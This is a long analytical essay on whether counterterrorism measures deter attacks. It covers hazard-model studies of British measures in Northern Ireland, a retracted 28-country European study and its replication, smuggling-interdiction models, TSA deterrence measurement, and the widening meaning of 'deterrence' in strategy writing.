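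Criminologists have looked for backlash more directly in Northern Ireland, where British governments tried a series of measures against the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and other armed groups. Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six of these measures in *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (2009), using data on attacks from 1969 to 1992.

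| Measure | Date | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Falls Road curfew | July 1970 | Soldiers sealed off a Catholic part of Belfast and searched it for weapons |
| Internment | August 1971 to December 1975 | The authorities held suspects without trial |
| Operation Motorman | July 1972 | Thousands of troops retook "no-go" areas that armed groups controlled |
| Criminalisation | From the mid-1970s | The government began to treat newly convicted paramilitaries as ordinary criminals |
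| Loughgall | May 1987 | Special forces killed eight IRA members who were attacking a police station |
| Gibraltar | March 1988 | Special forces shot dead three unarmed IRA members |

Their method was a hazard model, the type that Dugan, LaFree and Piquero had used to study hijackings. It estimates the risk of a new attack as time passes since the last one. In a simple form:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₆x₆)

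h(t) is the risk of an attack t days after the previous one, and h₀(t) is the risk there would have been without any of the measures. Each x is 1 while a measure applies and 0 otherwise, and each b is the effect of that measure on the risk. If b is −0.69, the measure multiplies the risk by exp(−0.69), or about one half. If the risk is steady over time, an average gap of 10 days between attacks would then grow to about 20 days. With a b of +0.69, the risk would about double and the gap would shrink to about 5 days.

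The model improves on monthly or quarterly counts by using the exact date of every attack. It also lets the underlying risk vary with time, which helps because a group that has just attacked may be more likely than usual to attack again the next day.

Only Operation Motorman was followed by a significant fall in the risk of new attacks. Across all the measures, LaFree and his colleagues found more support for backlash than for deterrence.

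Internment shows how arrests could cause a backlash. Soldiers arrested hundreds of people in the first sweep, nearly all of them from the Catholic minority, and often because of old or mistaken intelligence. Men who had nothing to do with the IRA could be imprisoned anyway, so the threat of prison gave them little reason to stay out of it. The arrests also gave their brothers and neighbours a grievance.

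Motorman's success is difficult to interpret. Soldiers moved into streets where the IRA had been able to store explosives and prepare bombs undisturbed. Some IRA members may have decided that attacks were now too risky, while others lost the places where they had worked. Both effects lengthen the gap between attacks, so a hazard model can't separate them. The operation also came during the deadliest year of the conflict, when attacks were likely to fall somewhat whatever the army did.

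Timing can also make harsh measures seem to provoke violence when they don't. As with Israel's checkpoint closures, governments may bring in such measures because they expect trouble, which could account for some of the apparent backlash in Northern Ireland. It may also explain why Benmelech and colleagues found that each extra day of curfew in a Palestinian district was followed by about 6% more suicide bombers the next month.

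### The retracted study of 28 countries

Northern Ireland and the Palestinian territories are unusual, and one way to look beyond them is to compare many countries. In *Arrests and convictions but not sentence length deter terrorism*, Wolfowicz, Campedelli and colleagues (2023) compared 28 European Union member states from 2006 to 2021, using the annual terrorism reports of Europol, the EU's police agency.

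The researchers took their approach from research on ordinary crime, in which deterrence depends on an offender's chances of being arrested, charged and convicted and on the length of the sentence. They reported that higher arrest and conviction rates in one year went with less terrorism in the next. A 1% rise in the conviction rate went with a fall in terrorism of about 0.09%. Higher charge rates went with slightly more terrorism, and longer sentences did not seem to reduce it.

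Even if these results had been sound, the word "deter" in the title would have been too strong. Countries that arrest and convict more terrorists also have more terrorists in prison, so incapacitation would produce the same pattern. The disappointing result for sentence length would have been more interesting, because the effect of longer sentences is closer to a test of fear alone.

The results were not sound. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Imputations, Inverse Hyperbolic Sines, and Impossible Values*, tried to reproduce them as part of a project that rechecks papers in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the study. The study's files lacked some of the data and the code for its main tables, so he rebuilt the one version of the main model for which he had all the variables.

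#### Terrorism where there were no attacks

The most serious problem was in the measure of terrorism itself. Wolfowicz and colleagues said that they had divided each country's attacks by its population and applied a transformation called the inverse hyperbolic sine:

sinh⁻¹(x) = ln(x + √(x² + 1))

Researchers use the inverse hyperbolic sine because it behaves much like a logarithm for large numbers but, unlike a logarithm, is defined at zero, where its value is zero. The 305 country-years without an attack, out of the 420 in the terrorism model, should therefore all have had a value of exactly zero. In the dataset they had 292 different values, all above zero. Nine countries, including Malta and Estonia, had no attacks in the entire period, yet their supposed terrorism rates rose and fell from year to year.

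Across all countries, the measure had a slight negative correlation with the true attack rate, so a policy that lowered the measure did not necessarily reduce terrorism.

#### Rates that could not exist

The paper defined a country's arrest rate as its arrests divided by its attacks. Fitzgerald could not calculate the rate for the 72% of country-years without attacks, because that would mean dividing by zero. When he could calculate it, the rate was usually above 100%, because the police may arrest several people for one attack or arrest people for attacks in earlier years. Belgium's rate for 2018 was 16,600%, which a potential attacker could not have taken as his chance of being caught.

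The charge rate had a different fault, which was that Europol's reports contain no data on charges. Fitzgerald found that the dataset's charge figures most closely matched the number of people on trial.

#### Zeros in place of missing data

The paper nonetheless reported results from 420 country-years, with no missing data. Fitzgerald traced part of this to undisclosed *imputations*, values that researchers fill in where they have no data. Where Europol gave no average sentence, usually because a country had convicted nobody, the dataset recorded a sentence of zero years. It therefore treated Luxembourg, which had no attacks, as if it would have given a convicted terrorist no prison time. It also recorded a conviction rate of zero where courts had reached no verdicts.

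Replacing missing values with zeros inflates the correlations that the study was meant to measure. A country with no terrorism has no terrorists to convict or sentence, so its terrorism, convictions and sentences all become zero together. The zeros can also be wrong. Britain left the EU in 2020 and dropped out of Europol's figures, and the dataset gave it no attacks, arrests or convictions for 2021. British police arrested 169 people for terrorism offences that year.

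After removing the values that should have been missing, Fitzgerald had at most 180 country-years left, 57% fewer than the paper reported. The table compares the published estimates with his own. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Measure in the previous year | Published | Rebuilt from the paper's formulas | Rebuilt from likely substitutes | Imputations removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
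| Arrests | −0.018* | +0.00001 | −0.003* | −0.011 |
| Charges | +0.016* | −0.0001 | +0.004* | +0.019 |
| Convictions | −0.113* | −0.002 | −0.004* | −0.035 |
| Sentence length | +0.012* | +0.0002* | −0.00001 | +0.0008 |
| Country-years | 420 | 112 | 420 | 180 |

The "likely substitutes" are other variables in the dataset that have a value for every country-year. Fitzgerald suspects that the published estimates came from these, since the formulas in the paper leave only 112 usable cases. Every estimate from both attempts was at least 77.7% smaller than the published figure.

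For the last column, he also measured attacks, arrests, charges and convictions per 100,000 people and allowed for fixed differences between countries. At first only charges looked significant, but that result disappeared once he corrected for testing four measures at once.

All four estimates in the last column point in the same direction as the published ones. But the estimate for arrests is too imprecise to show whether arrests deter, because it is compatible with a benefit, no effect or some harm.

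#### The retraction

Fitzgerald thanks Wolfowicz and Campedelli for answering questions about the paper, but when he asked how they had built the impossible terrorism measure, they were unable to respond at the time. He later announced on Bluesky that the journal had published his critique and that the original paper was "now retracted". RePEc's online list of his publications, *Jack Fitzgerald*, lists the critique in the February 2026 issue.

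People often keep citing papers after they are retracted, and the retracted paper by Wolfowicz and colleagues has a title that is easy to quote. The Hebrew University's online record still presents the paper as an ordinary article. Anyone who cites it as evidence that arrests deter terrorism is citing a result that nobody has been able to reproduce.

### The same arrest in two countries

Even with better data, a 28-country average could hide differences between countries. Wolfowicz and Salama (2025), in *Do arrests (and killings) deter violent extremism?*, also used hazard models and found that arrests affected the risk of later violence differently in Canada and Sweden. They warn that results from a single country may not apply to others.

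If arrests cut attacks by a fifth in one country and raise them by a fifth in another, the average effect is roughly zero, and a government that relied on that average would be wrong in both places. The difference could come from the police, the movements they face or how the public sees an arrest, and two countries are too few to tell which. But the comparison is a good reason not to generalize from the Northern Irish results on crackdowns or the Israeli results on arrests.

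### Killing or capturing

Governments that can reach a suspect often have to choose between killing him and capturing him. Both incapacitate him, but it is difficult to establish whether a killing also deters others. Writers disagree over whether such a policy should be called "deterrence".

*War-Fighting or Enhanced Policing?* (Lehrke and Schomaker, 2015) compared killing and capturing in the American-led campaign against terrorism from 2001 to 2011. Its measures of killing were drone strikes, the removal of group leaders and troop levels in Afghanistan and Iraq. Its measures of capturing were ordinary arrests, the number of detainees and renditions, in which a government seizes a suspect and moves him to another country outside the normal legal process. The study found that renditions seemed effective and drone strikes seemed counterproductive.

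Stronger defences had a much larger effect than either. They reduced attacks in the West and shifted them to other parts of the world, especially Iraq and Afghanistan. This displacement was on a far larger scale than a move from embassies to hotels, and it harmed people living in the countries where the West was fighting.

The finding on drones is uncertain because eleven years of worldwide totals provide few independent observations. Governments are also likely to launch more strikes when a group is growing, which makes the strikes appear to increase terrorism. But Benmelech and colleagues cite a narrower study by Johnston and Sarbahi, which found that strikes on senior al-Qaeda leaders in Pakistan were associated with less terrorism.

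Israeli studies also suggest that capture works better than killing. Benmelech and colleagues found no clear effect of targeted killings on suicide attacks. They cite work by Kaplan and others in which killings were associated with more suicide attacks and arrests with fewer. *Does Incapacitation Effectively Deter the Occurrence of Terror Attacks?* (2025), a study of monthly figures from 2009 to 2023, reports that imprisonment reduced attacks, while killing attackers ("neutralization") had no significant effect.

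There are good reasons to expect such a difference. Interrogators can question a prisoner, and his answers may lead them to the rest of his cell, whereas killing a commander loses whatever he knew and may make his followers want revenge. But the comparison is somewhat biased against killing. According to Benmelech and colleagues, the Israeli army preferred other methods and turned to killings mostly in very violent periods, in areas where it lacked firm control. Arrests therefore took place where the army was already strong, which may explain some of their apparent advantage.

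The 2025 study also treats incapacitation as a kind of deterrence, much as Sin's definition does. Its summary calls imprisonment a deterrent, and counts injuries to attackers as deterrents too because they reduce "human capacities".

### What is left for deterrence

Arrests have the best record of any measure here. Kaplan's team, Fallah and the 2025 study all found fewer attacks when Israel arrested or imprisoned more people. But all three examined the same conflict, and none separated people who were afraid to attack from people who couldn't because they were in custody. Incapacitation is the simpler explanation, since it needs no assumption about what anyone was thinking.

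The one study that tried to measure fear separately found a small, local effect that lasted about a month, and Fallah's reanalysis makes even that doubtful. The evidence that harsh measures provoke attacks when they affect uninvolved people is somewhat better, because it comes from two conflicts and includes opinion surveys as well as attack counts, but it is still far from conclusive.

A government can justify arresting people who plan bombings because the arrests take them off the streets, even if they deter no one else. A punishment that removes no attacker, such as demolishing a family's home, can be justified only if it deters, and the evidence for deterrence is weakest for these punishments.

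## Can evidence from attackers, experiments and security agencies show deterrence directly?

Researchers who count attacks must infer what the attackers were thinking. Asking the attackers, or reading what they wrote to one another, would be more direct. Good records of that kind are rare, so researchers have also turned to experiments and to evidence from other crimes. Security agencies could, in principle, measure what their own guards and scanners discourage.

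### What attackers say

Testimony is the only evidence that bears directly on an attacker's reasons. Suppose the police find a letter from a bomber to his commander. It says that the explosives and the van are ready, but that he has called off the attack because the new guards at the embassy would stop him at the gate. The letter would meet all four conditions for calling him deterred, which no count of attacks can do.

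The letter is most convincing if he wrote it before anyone caught him and if other evidence, such as explosives in his garage, supports it. But even a private message can mislead, because a plotter would rather tell his commander that the police were everywhere than admit he never found the equipment. This is a reason for caution about Faris's message that the weather was "too hot".

Propaganda is harder to use as evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives an example in *Aviation Security* (2017). In 2014 an online al-Qaeda magazine encouraged would-be attackers to avoid airports with a certain security measure. Officials at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, saw this as evidence that the measure deters attackers. The magazine's advice suggests that someone in al-Qaeda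 took the measure seriously. But it doesn't show that any reader gave up an attack, and it may simply send attackers to other airports.

Prisoners have more reasons to mislead. A man who says the guards scared him off may want a shorter sentence, or may be hiding a plot his friends are still working on. Amjad Abidi, the Islamic Jihad leader who said the West Bank barrier had made him change targets, was talking to Israeli interrogators, who would have welcomed that answer. His group's own messages from the time would be better evidence.

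Prisoners are also unrepresentative, because the threat failed to stop most of them. Prison may then change how they see the risk. In 1989, interviewers working for the US Customs Service asked drug smugglers in American prisons what odds of being caught, convicted and imprisoned would make them stop. Of the 104 smugglers, 83 said a 1-in-10 chance would be enough. When the interviewers asked about a former associate in the business, only 43 of 92 thought that chance would stop him.

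Some of the prisoners said they had underestimated the risks before their arrest, and the interviewers thought the answers about associates were a better guide to smugglers still at work. Answers to the first question alone would have suggested that a small risk of prison deters four smugglers in five.

#### What the attacker knew

A record also has to show what the attacker believed about the defences. Thompson (2021), in *Validating Deterrence Models for Scanning Technologies*, examined 56 attempts to smuggle radioactive material across borders, looking for smugglers who went ahead despite expecting a high chance of detection. About 20 of the attempts after 2004 seemed to fit, because many border posts had radiation monitors by then. Eleven of these had other explanations, such as a bribed official or a crossing where routine checks had stopped. In the remaining nine, the smugglers may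 not have known about new monitors, or may have been counting on corrupt guards. None of the 56 cases clearly shows a smuggler who knew the risk and went ahead anyway.

Cases of smugglers who turned back are even harder to find. Thompson mentions a 2016 GAO report alluding to at least one case in which officials later learned that scanners had deterred a crossing. But he had no estimate of how likely the smugglers thought they were to be caught, so he couldn't work out how much risk it had taken to stop them.

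The evidence on terrorist groups is no better. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, reviewed research on whether violent extremist organisations can be deterred and called the evidence weak and contradictory. It found no specific studies of threats to punish such organisations directly.

### Evidence from ordinary crime

Janice Gross Stein and Richard Ned Lebow had argued that few international crises were real tests of deterrence, and Stein later looked for better tests in criminology. In *Testing Deterrence by Denial*, Stein and Levi (2023) draw on experiments and on quasi-experiments, which compare people or places that already differ in how well protected they are. They conclude that hardened targets and human guards can deter terrorism, that public surveillance is less effective, and that denial works by raising the risk of failure. From studies of individual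 offenders, gangs and mafias, they also infer that denial would not shift terrorism elsewhere.

The experimental results come from studies of crime, so they apply to terrorism only by analogy. They are still useful because a good experiment can separate deterrence from changed intent or incapacity, which most studies of terrorism cannot do. If researchers decide at random who faces a threat, the two groups should start with similar intentions and abilities, so a later difference between them is unlikely to come from a change in either.

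Khadjavi notes in *Deterrence works for criminals* that laboratory experiments also avoid the problem of incapacitation, because nobody goes to prison. In several such experiments, students broke the rules less when the expected punishment rose. But students are not the usual targets of criminal law, and they are even less like people who are willing to die. Khadjavi also cites a survey of prisoners that cast doubt on whether such incentives work on criminals.

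#### Gangs and bank robbers

Gangs are a closer comparison. In *focused deterrence*, the police identify the members of a violent gang, warn them that another shooting will bring penalties for the whole group, and usually offer help to those who want to leave. The warning is conditional, as Trager and Zagorcheva say a deterrent threat must be. The systematic review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (2021) finds that these programmes reduce crime overall, with the largest effects on gangs and the smallest on drug markets. None of the studies it covers found significant displacement of crime into surrounding areas.

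START also reports that criminological evidence suggests extremist groups can be deterred in much the same way as gangs. The comparison depends on the police knowing whom to warn, and they can't call an undiscovered terrorist cell to a meeting as they can known gang members. Gang programmes also combine threats with arrests and offers of help, so some of their effect may come from incapacitation or changed intent.

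Stein and Levi's inference about displacement is the least convincing part of their case. A guard makes a bank 35 to 40% less likely to be robbed, but more than half of the robberies avoided move to unguarded banks nearby. A terrorist choosing between an embassy and a hotel seems more like a bank robber than a gang member feuding over one street. START concludes, partly from Enders and Sandler's work, that extra security often just leads extremist groups to switch tactics or targets.

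Even for ordinary crime, deterrence has modest success. Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* summarises a large literature showing that deterrence often changes behaviour, and that people's belief that they will be punished matters most. But he adds that researchers consider deterrence a costly way to achieve small gains, and that other approaches do as well or better for less.

### Anthony's model of risk

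Robert Anthony, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Virginia, used the prison interviews to estimate how much risk it takes to stop a smuggler. If P is the chance of interception, he found that the share of smugglers still willing to go, W, follows a simple rule:

W = 1 if P ≤ P₀

W = (P₀ / P)^1.03 if P > P₀

P₀ is a threshold below which smugglers ignore the risk altogether. In the interviews it ranged from about 2% to 8%, depending on the penalty and on whether the prisoner was speaking for himself or for an associate. With a threshold of 5%, the rule gives these results for 100 potential smugglers:

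| Chance of interception | Attempts | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 |
| 10% | 49 | 5 |
| 20% | 24 | 5 |
| 50% | 9 | 5 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 |

Five of the 100 would go even if they were certain to be caught. Some prisoners explained that the money they received in advance supported their families better than the wages they could have earned during their time in prison.

The last column stays at about 5 because attempts fall almost exactly as fast as the chance of interception rises. If a customs service judged itself by the number of smugglers it caught, a policy that deterred 91 out of 100 would look the same as one that deterred nobody.

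#### The test in Peru

Anthony checked the model against real operations. The most striking operation was in Peru, where from 1995 the air force, with American help, forced down or shot down planes carrying cocaine base to Colombia. It intercepted only 8 to 12% of flights, but traffic fell to less than 15% of its previous level. During an earlier operation that tightly limited the use of force, flights had continued much as before.

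This is good evidence that pilots stopped flying out of fear. Intercepting one flight in ten can't directly remove 85% of the traffic, and most pilots are unlikely to have lost interest in the money just as the shooting began. Killing pilots also incapacitates them, but that would play a larger part over time, and traffic fell sharply within months.

The operation did not necessarily stop people from smuggling. Under Anthony's rule, a trafficker who switches from a plane to a boat counts as deterred, although he has only been displaced. In *Deterrence: An Empirical Psychological Model*, Anthony says that deterrence had ended nearly all direct smuggling flights into the United States but had not brought a strategic victory over the whole cocaine network.

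Researchers also disagree about how likely detection must be before it deters smugglers. Thompson assumes, based on earlier studies of enforcement operations and interviews with smugglers, that deterrence starts only when the chance of detection passes 30% and then rises steadily until detection is certain. Anthony's highest threshold is 13%, for operations in which smugglers mainly risked losing their drugs and vehicles. Even with that threshold, more than half of smugglers would have given up at a 30% chance of detection.

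#### Do smugglers resemble terrorists?

Anthony also applied his approach to the preparations for 11 September. He reports that deterrence seems to influence the decisions of terrorists who plan complex plots. This is plausible, since plotters who prepare for years have many chances to worry about being caught. But this evidence comes from only one plot, which the hijackers carried out.

The main difficulty in applying the model to terrorists is that they may define failure differently. A courier fails if customs officers find his one load. A terrorist group, as Thompson notes, may need only one of its attempts to succeed. If each attempt has a chance p of being stopped, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is

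pⁿ

If each attempt has a 50% chance of being intercepted, a courier fails half the time, but a group that sends four teams has only a 6% chance of losing all of them, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts rarely are, because police who catch one team may find the others. Even so, a group with many recruits can tolerate risks that would deter a courier.

Pilots on the Peru route also had different motives from suicide bombers. They charged about $20,000 if they expected no opposition and $200,000 if they faced a small risk of being shot down. Once that risk passed a few per cent, few would fly even for $2 million. A suicide bomber has already accepted death, so the part of the model based on lethal force hardly applies to him. He might still care a great deal about the chance of being stopped before he reaches the target.

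Smugglers can also learn the real odds of being scanned. Thompson calculates that a criminal organisation needs about 40 observations to estimate the vehicle scanning rate to within 15 percentage points, and about 200 to get within 5. A terrorist who will attack only once has to go by what he sees and hears. He could be easier to deter than a smuggler if the guards look more effective than they are, or harder to deter if he never notices them.

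Thompson doubts that results from Colombian smugglers apply even to Mexican ones. Applying them to terrorists is a much bigger step, and airports shouldn't use Anthony's thresholds to decide how many guards they need. The broader pattern is more believable. People may ignore small risks and give up in large numbers as the risk grows, while a few carry on.

### Judging one security measure against another

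A government choosing between guards and dogs may only need to know which would put attackers off more, not how many attacks either would prevent. Morral and Jackson (2009) offer a framework for this comparison in *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, a paper for RAND. They argue that security deters mainly by changing terrorists' views of "utilities, disutilities, and uncertainty" (quoted in E-International Relations). The analyst therefore asks how each measure changes what attackers expect to gain, what they expect to lose and how sure they are of either.

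The framework separates strategic, operational and tactical deterrence, which roughly mean deterring a group from terrorism altogether, from a kind of operation, or only from a particular target or method. It also covers how attackers will adapt. According to RAND's description, successful deterrence may increase the danger to other targets, including ones the defender values more, which the paper calls *risk transfer*.

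In an invented example of such a comparison, an attacker values a successful attack on an airport at 100 and one on a shopping centre at 40, and counts failure at either as a loss of 50. If he thinks he has a 60% chance of succeeding at the airport, that attack is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 to him.

| Option | Chance of success, as he sees it | Worth to him |
|---|---|---|
| Airport as it is | 60% | 40 |
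| Airport with dogs | 50% | 25 |
| Airport with guards | 40% | 10 |
| Shopping centre | 90% | 31 |

Guards reduce the airport's appeal more than dogs do, so they have the greater relative deterrent value. But this attacker goes to the shopping centre in either case, so guards achieve no more than dogs would. If an attack there would kill more people, either measure makes things worse.

To make this kind of comparison, a government has to consider where attackers will go next. But the figures in the third column depend on what attackers believe and want, which an analyst who has never spoken to an attacker can only guess.

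### What the TSA knew

In 2017, GAO found that the TSA had ways to measure how well its aviation security detected and disrupted threats, but not how well it deterred them. The gap was most serious for the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on certain flights. The service cost about $800 million in the 2015 financial year, and officials described deterring attacks as one of its main contributions. When asked for evidence, they pointed out that nobody had hijacked an American airliner since 2002. GAO reported that they had nothing specific to show that air marshals were the reason. Reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who fight back would also explain the absence of hijackings.

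Officials also said, again without data, that dogs, body scanners and officers who watch passengers for suspicious behaviour had a deterrent effect. GAO had found that 175 of the 178 sources the TSA cited for its list of suspicious behaviours gave no valid evidence for the list. The behaviour officers might still deter a bomber who believed they could spot him, but nobody had tested whether they did.

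#### Why covert tests don't measure deterrence

By 2017 the TSA was running about 12,000 covert tests a year, in which testers, often called a *red team*, tried to get weapons or fake bombs past the screeners. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that tests in September 2015 had exposed failures of technology, procedure and staff, with "layers of security simply missing", as quoted at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives.

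These tests estimate how often screeners catch people who try to get through, but not how many people the security deters from trying. The testers can't be deterred, because their job is to take a fake bomb to the checkpoint however good the security looks.

Detecting bombs is also different from deterring bombers. A hidden scanner can't deter people who don't know about it, even if it finds every bomb, and a broken scanner in plain view may deter many people until they learn that it doesn't work. A poor test result therefore shows that a checkpoint is bad at stopping bombers, but the checkpoint may still deter them.

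Researchers at CREATE, a government-funded centre that studies the risk of terrorism, suggested to GAO that letting the testers choose their own method of attack would improve the tests. If most testers avoided airports with dogs, that would be a clue to what real attackers avoid, and a better one if the testers could also decide not to attack. But they would still know more about the system than most terrorists do, and they wouldn't risk prison or death.

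#### The follow-up

GAO recommended that the TSA look for ways to assess deterrence, starting with the air marshals. From 2018 to 2021 the TSA studied "threat shifting", meaning how attackers respond to the security they think they face. It looked at checkpoints, explosives tests on checked baggage and air marshals, and examined how it could push attackers towards less dangerous choices by changing how visible, frequent or predictable its measures were. In 2021 another part of the Department of Homeland Security studied whether anyone could measure the deterrent effect of dogs that screen passengers.

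GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented. TSA officials said they had used the findings when considering whether to screen aviation workers. But GAO had asked only that the agency pursue methods of assessing deterrence, and its update gives no estimate of how many attacks any measure prevented or moved. The TSA's aim had also become more modest, since shifting an attacker to a less dangerous plan does not prevent an attack.

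### Which evidence separates deterrence best?

For claims about terrorists, these kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows, from best to worst.

1. Private messages from before an arrest, backed by proof that the writer had the means to attack. They can rule out incapacity, disruption and changed intent in a single case, but they are rare and may contain excuses.
2. Threats that a government turns on and off, as in Peru. If behaviour follows the threat while few people are caught, fear is the likeliest explanation, though researchers still have to look for displacement. The Peruvian evidence concerns smugglers, so a terrorist case would be needed to make full use of this method.
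3. Statements by prisoners. They give reasons, but the prisoner may be lying, and people who never got as far as a plot are missing.
4. Experiments and studies of ordinary crime. A randomised experiment isolates deterrence better than anything above it on this list, but only among the people it tests. For terrorists, it shows that deterrence is plausible.
5. Comparisons of the kind Morral and Jackson propose, and exercises in which testers choose their own attack. These can suggest which measures an attacker would avoid, if the assumptions about him are right.
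6. Covert tests and counts of arrests. They help to measure detection and disruption, but can't show how many people stayed away.
7. A long period without attacks, which fits deterrence and all its rivals.

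## How did "deterrence" come to cover so many kinds of influence?

Most people would recognise guards, fences, prison sentences and air strikes as attempts at deterrence. Since 2002, scholars and officials have also used the word for religious arguments against suicide bombing, quick recovery after an attack and leaving a group alone if it behaves. They widened its meaning step by step, usually because the older idea seemed not to address some part of the problem.

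### Influence, with deterrence as one part

After 11 September 2001, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, wanted a framework for deterring terrorists. Nuclear deterrence had given American planners a clear theory during the Cold War, and much of the world had come to accept it as legitimate. DARPA asked researchers to work out what al-Qaeda members valued and how the United States could put it at risk.

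In *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, a RAND study requested by DARPA, Davis and Jenkins (2002) departed somewhat from the request by calling deterrence "too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism. The United States was trying to destroy al-Qaeda, and al-Qaeda knew it, so Washington had little to offer in return for restraint. They also doubted that groups built around violence could give it up, since violence brings them status and recruits, and a leader who urges moderation risks being killed by his own side.

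Davis and Jenkins proposed "influence" instead of deterrence and drew it as a ladder with ten rungs. The lowest four are co-opting people (giving them a stake in the outcome), offering them rewards, persuading them, and dissuading them from a particular course. The other six all have "deter" in their names, and range from threats to "deter next time by crushing now", which means destroying one group partly to frighten others. Deterrence was now only one part of a larger strategy, but it already covered a broad range of actions.

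The best reason for the change was that al-Qaeda depended on financiers, recruiters, preachers and sympathetic communities as well as bombers, and the same pressure would not work on all of them. A rich man who secretly sends money has a comfortable life to lose. Even a bomber who is willing to die may not want to die in an attack that fails. Davis and Jenkins thought that states generally had to eradicate terrorists driven by action or religious commitment, such as al-Qaeda's leaders. But they also thought that many people around those leaders had practical political aims and might respond to inducements.

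Davis and Jenkins used the word "deterrence" even for a proposal that involved no threat. They thought biological attacks would be much less likely if everyone in the Middle East believed that a disease released in America would spread back to the region and kill huge numbers there. The United States only had to encourage discussion of this danger, and the harm to the attackers would come from the disease rather than from any American action.

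### Threatening a group's cause

Trager and Zagorcheva quoted the "too limiting" line as an example of the pessimism they were arguing against. They kept the word "deterrence" and used it more strictly than Davis and Jenkins had, excluding persuasion, economic aid and the promotion of democracy. But they borrowed Davis and Jenkins's view of a terrorist group as a system of different people, and asked whom a state could threaten, when, and with what.

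Their answer to "when" was early. In their account, someone involved in a plot is deterred when the risk of punishment outweighs the value of a successful attack multiplied by its chance of success. In symbols, that is

qC > sB

where q is the chance of detection and punishment, C the cost of the punishment, s the chance that the attack succeeds and B its value to him. Suppose that a successful attack is worth 100 to a financier. Just before the attack, the plan has an 80% chance of success and he has a 50% chance of being caught, so only a punishment he rates as worse than 160 will deter him. Two years earlier, the plan might have had a 10% chance of success. Even if his chance of being caught was then only 20%, any punishment worse than 50 would have been enough. The early stages of a plot are often the hardest to detect, as Trager and Zagorcheva admit, but the threat doesn't have to be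 as frightening.

They proposed deterring people who would risk anything for their cause by threatening the cause itself. Most of the 42 foreign groups on the US State Department's terrorism list at the time cared mainly about a struggle at home. The United States could offer to stay out of that struggle as long as a group did not help al-Qaeda, and threaten to join the other side if it did. Their main example was the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a Muslim separatist group in the southern Philippines. The American and Philippine governments were accommodating some of its political goals, and could stop if it worked with al-Qaeda or with Jemaah Islamiah, an Islamist network in Southeast Asia.

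This policy still contains a threat and an offer, so Trager and Zagorcheva mainly widened the list of things a state could threaten. They had a Cold War precedent. According to Davis and Jenkins, American planners from the mid-1970s tried to identify what Soviet leaders valued most, such as the Communist Party's system of control, and to put it at risk in a nuclear war.

### Making it easier to hold back

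U.S. Strategic Command's *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006) lists three ways to deter an opponent: denying benefits, imposing costs and "encouraging adversary restraint". The third, an addition that is not a threat, means convincing the opponent that he can accept what will happen if he does nothing.

The planners added it because an opponent may attack even when he expects the attack to hurt him. Before Pearl Harbor, many senior Japanese officers knew a war with the United States would probably end in defeat. But Japan's leaders thought it would be worse to go without the raw materials they had lost access to. If they rated war at −40 and restraint at −60 (the numbers are invented), they would choose war. The United States could have tried to deter them by making war look worse than −60 or restraint look better than −40.

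A defender can reward an adversary's restraint or reduce the disadvantages of it. India's promise not to use nuclear weapons first rewards restraint, because Pakistan can avoid an Indian nuclear strike by not starting a nuclear war. India gives up little by making this promise, since its defence plans don't depend on striking first.

The planners used the Gulf War of 1991 to show how the three methods fit together. The United States wanted to keep Saddam Hussein from using chemical weapons against the forces liberating Kuwait. It deployed missile defences to reduce what he could gain from using them. President George H. W. Bush warned him that Americans would "demand the strongest possible response", which many people took as a nuclear threat. The coalition also said it aimed only to free Kuwait, which gave Saddam reason to think he could lose the war and keep his country. Iraq did not use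 chemical weapons, but because the United States used all three methods at once, we can't tell from the outcome which of them mattered, or whether any did.

Trager and Zagorcheva had already warned that a stronger threat can weaken the offer that goes with it. If a country builds more nuclear weapons, for example, its rival may stop believing its promise not to attack. But the offer they described was a promise not to carry out the threat, while Strategic Command's version also allows the defender to improve the position of an opponent who shows restraint.

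That same year, President George W. Bush's administration reversed its earlier view and, in its *National Strategy for Combating Terrorism*, called for a range of deterrence strategies suited to different adversaries.

### Attacking the justification for violence

Alex Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, argued that Davis and Jenkins were wrong to separate influence from deterrence, because deterrence had always been about influencing opponents. He called their distinction "a little disingenuous – and a lot misleading", and said they had defined deterrence narrowly and then rejected it for being narrow.

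Wilner started from the work of the British strategist Michael Quinlan, who traced deterrence to the human habit of considering consequences before acting. Quinlan also pointed out that few political groups have valued only territory and physical possessions. Wilner reasoned that if a terrorist group values its religious standing, a government should be able to threaten that standing without using force.

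He developed this idea into a theory of deterrence by *delegitimization*, weakening the religious, moral or political justification for violence. His chapter in *Deterrence in the 21st Century*, edited by Ouellet, D'Agata and Stewart, restates the argument. Islamic law generally treats suicide as a sin, so a group like al-Qaeda has to explain why a suicide bombing is permissible. If respected scholars reject the explanation, some recruits may decide the act is wrong. The group's leaders may also hold back, even if they still think the act is right, because they fear losing recruits, money or public sympathy.

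These are two different effects. The recruit has changed his mind about whether violence is justified, while the leader has weighed the consequences he would face from his own supporters. A government may, however, have helped the scholars reach those supporters.

Wilner's evidence fits the leader's case better. Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, rebuked Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led its Iraqi branch, for extreme violence that was alienating Muslims. In 2005 Zarqawi's group bombed hotels in Amman, killing about 60 people, most of them Muslims, and felt the need to justify itself after a public outcry. Both episodes suggest that terrorist leaders worry about their reputations. But Zarqawi's own violence had done the damage, so neither episode is strong evidence that a government can deliberately produce the same effect.

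In 2008 Wilner also described al-Qaeda in Iraq as a shell of what it had been two years earlier. American troops and Iraqi tribes had been fighting the group throughout that time, so it is hard to attribute its decline to lost legitimacy. The group later grew into Islamic State.

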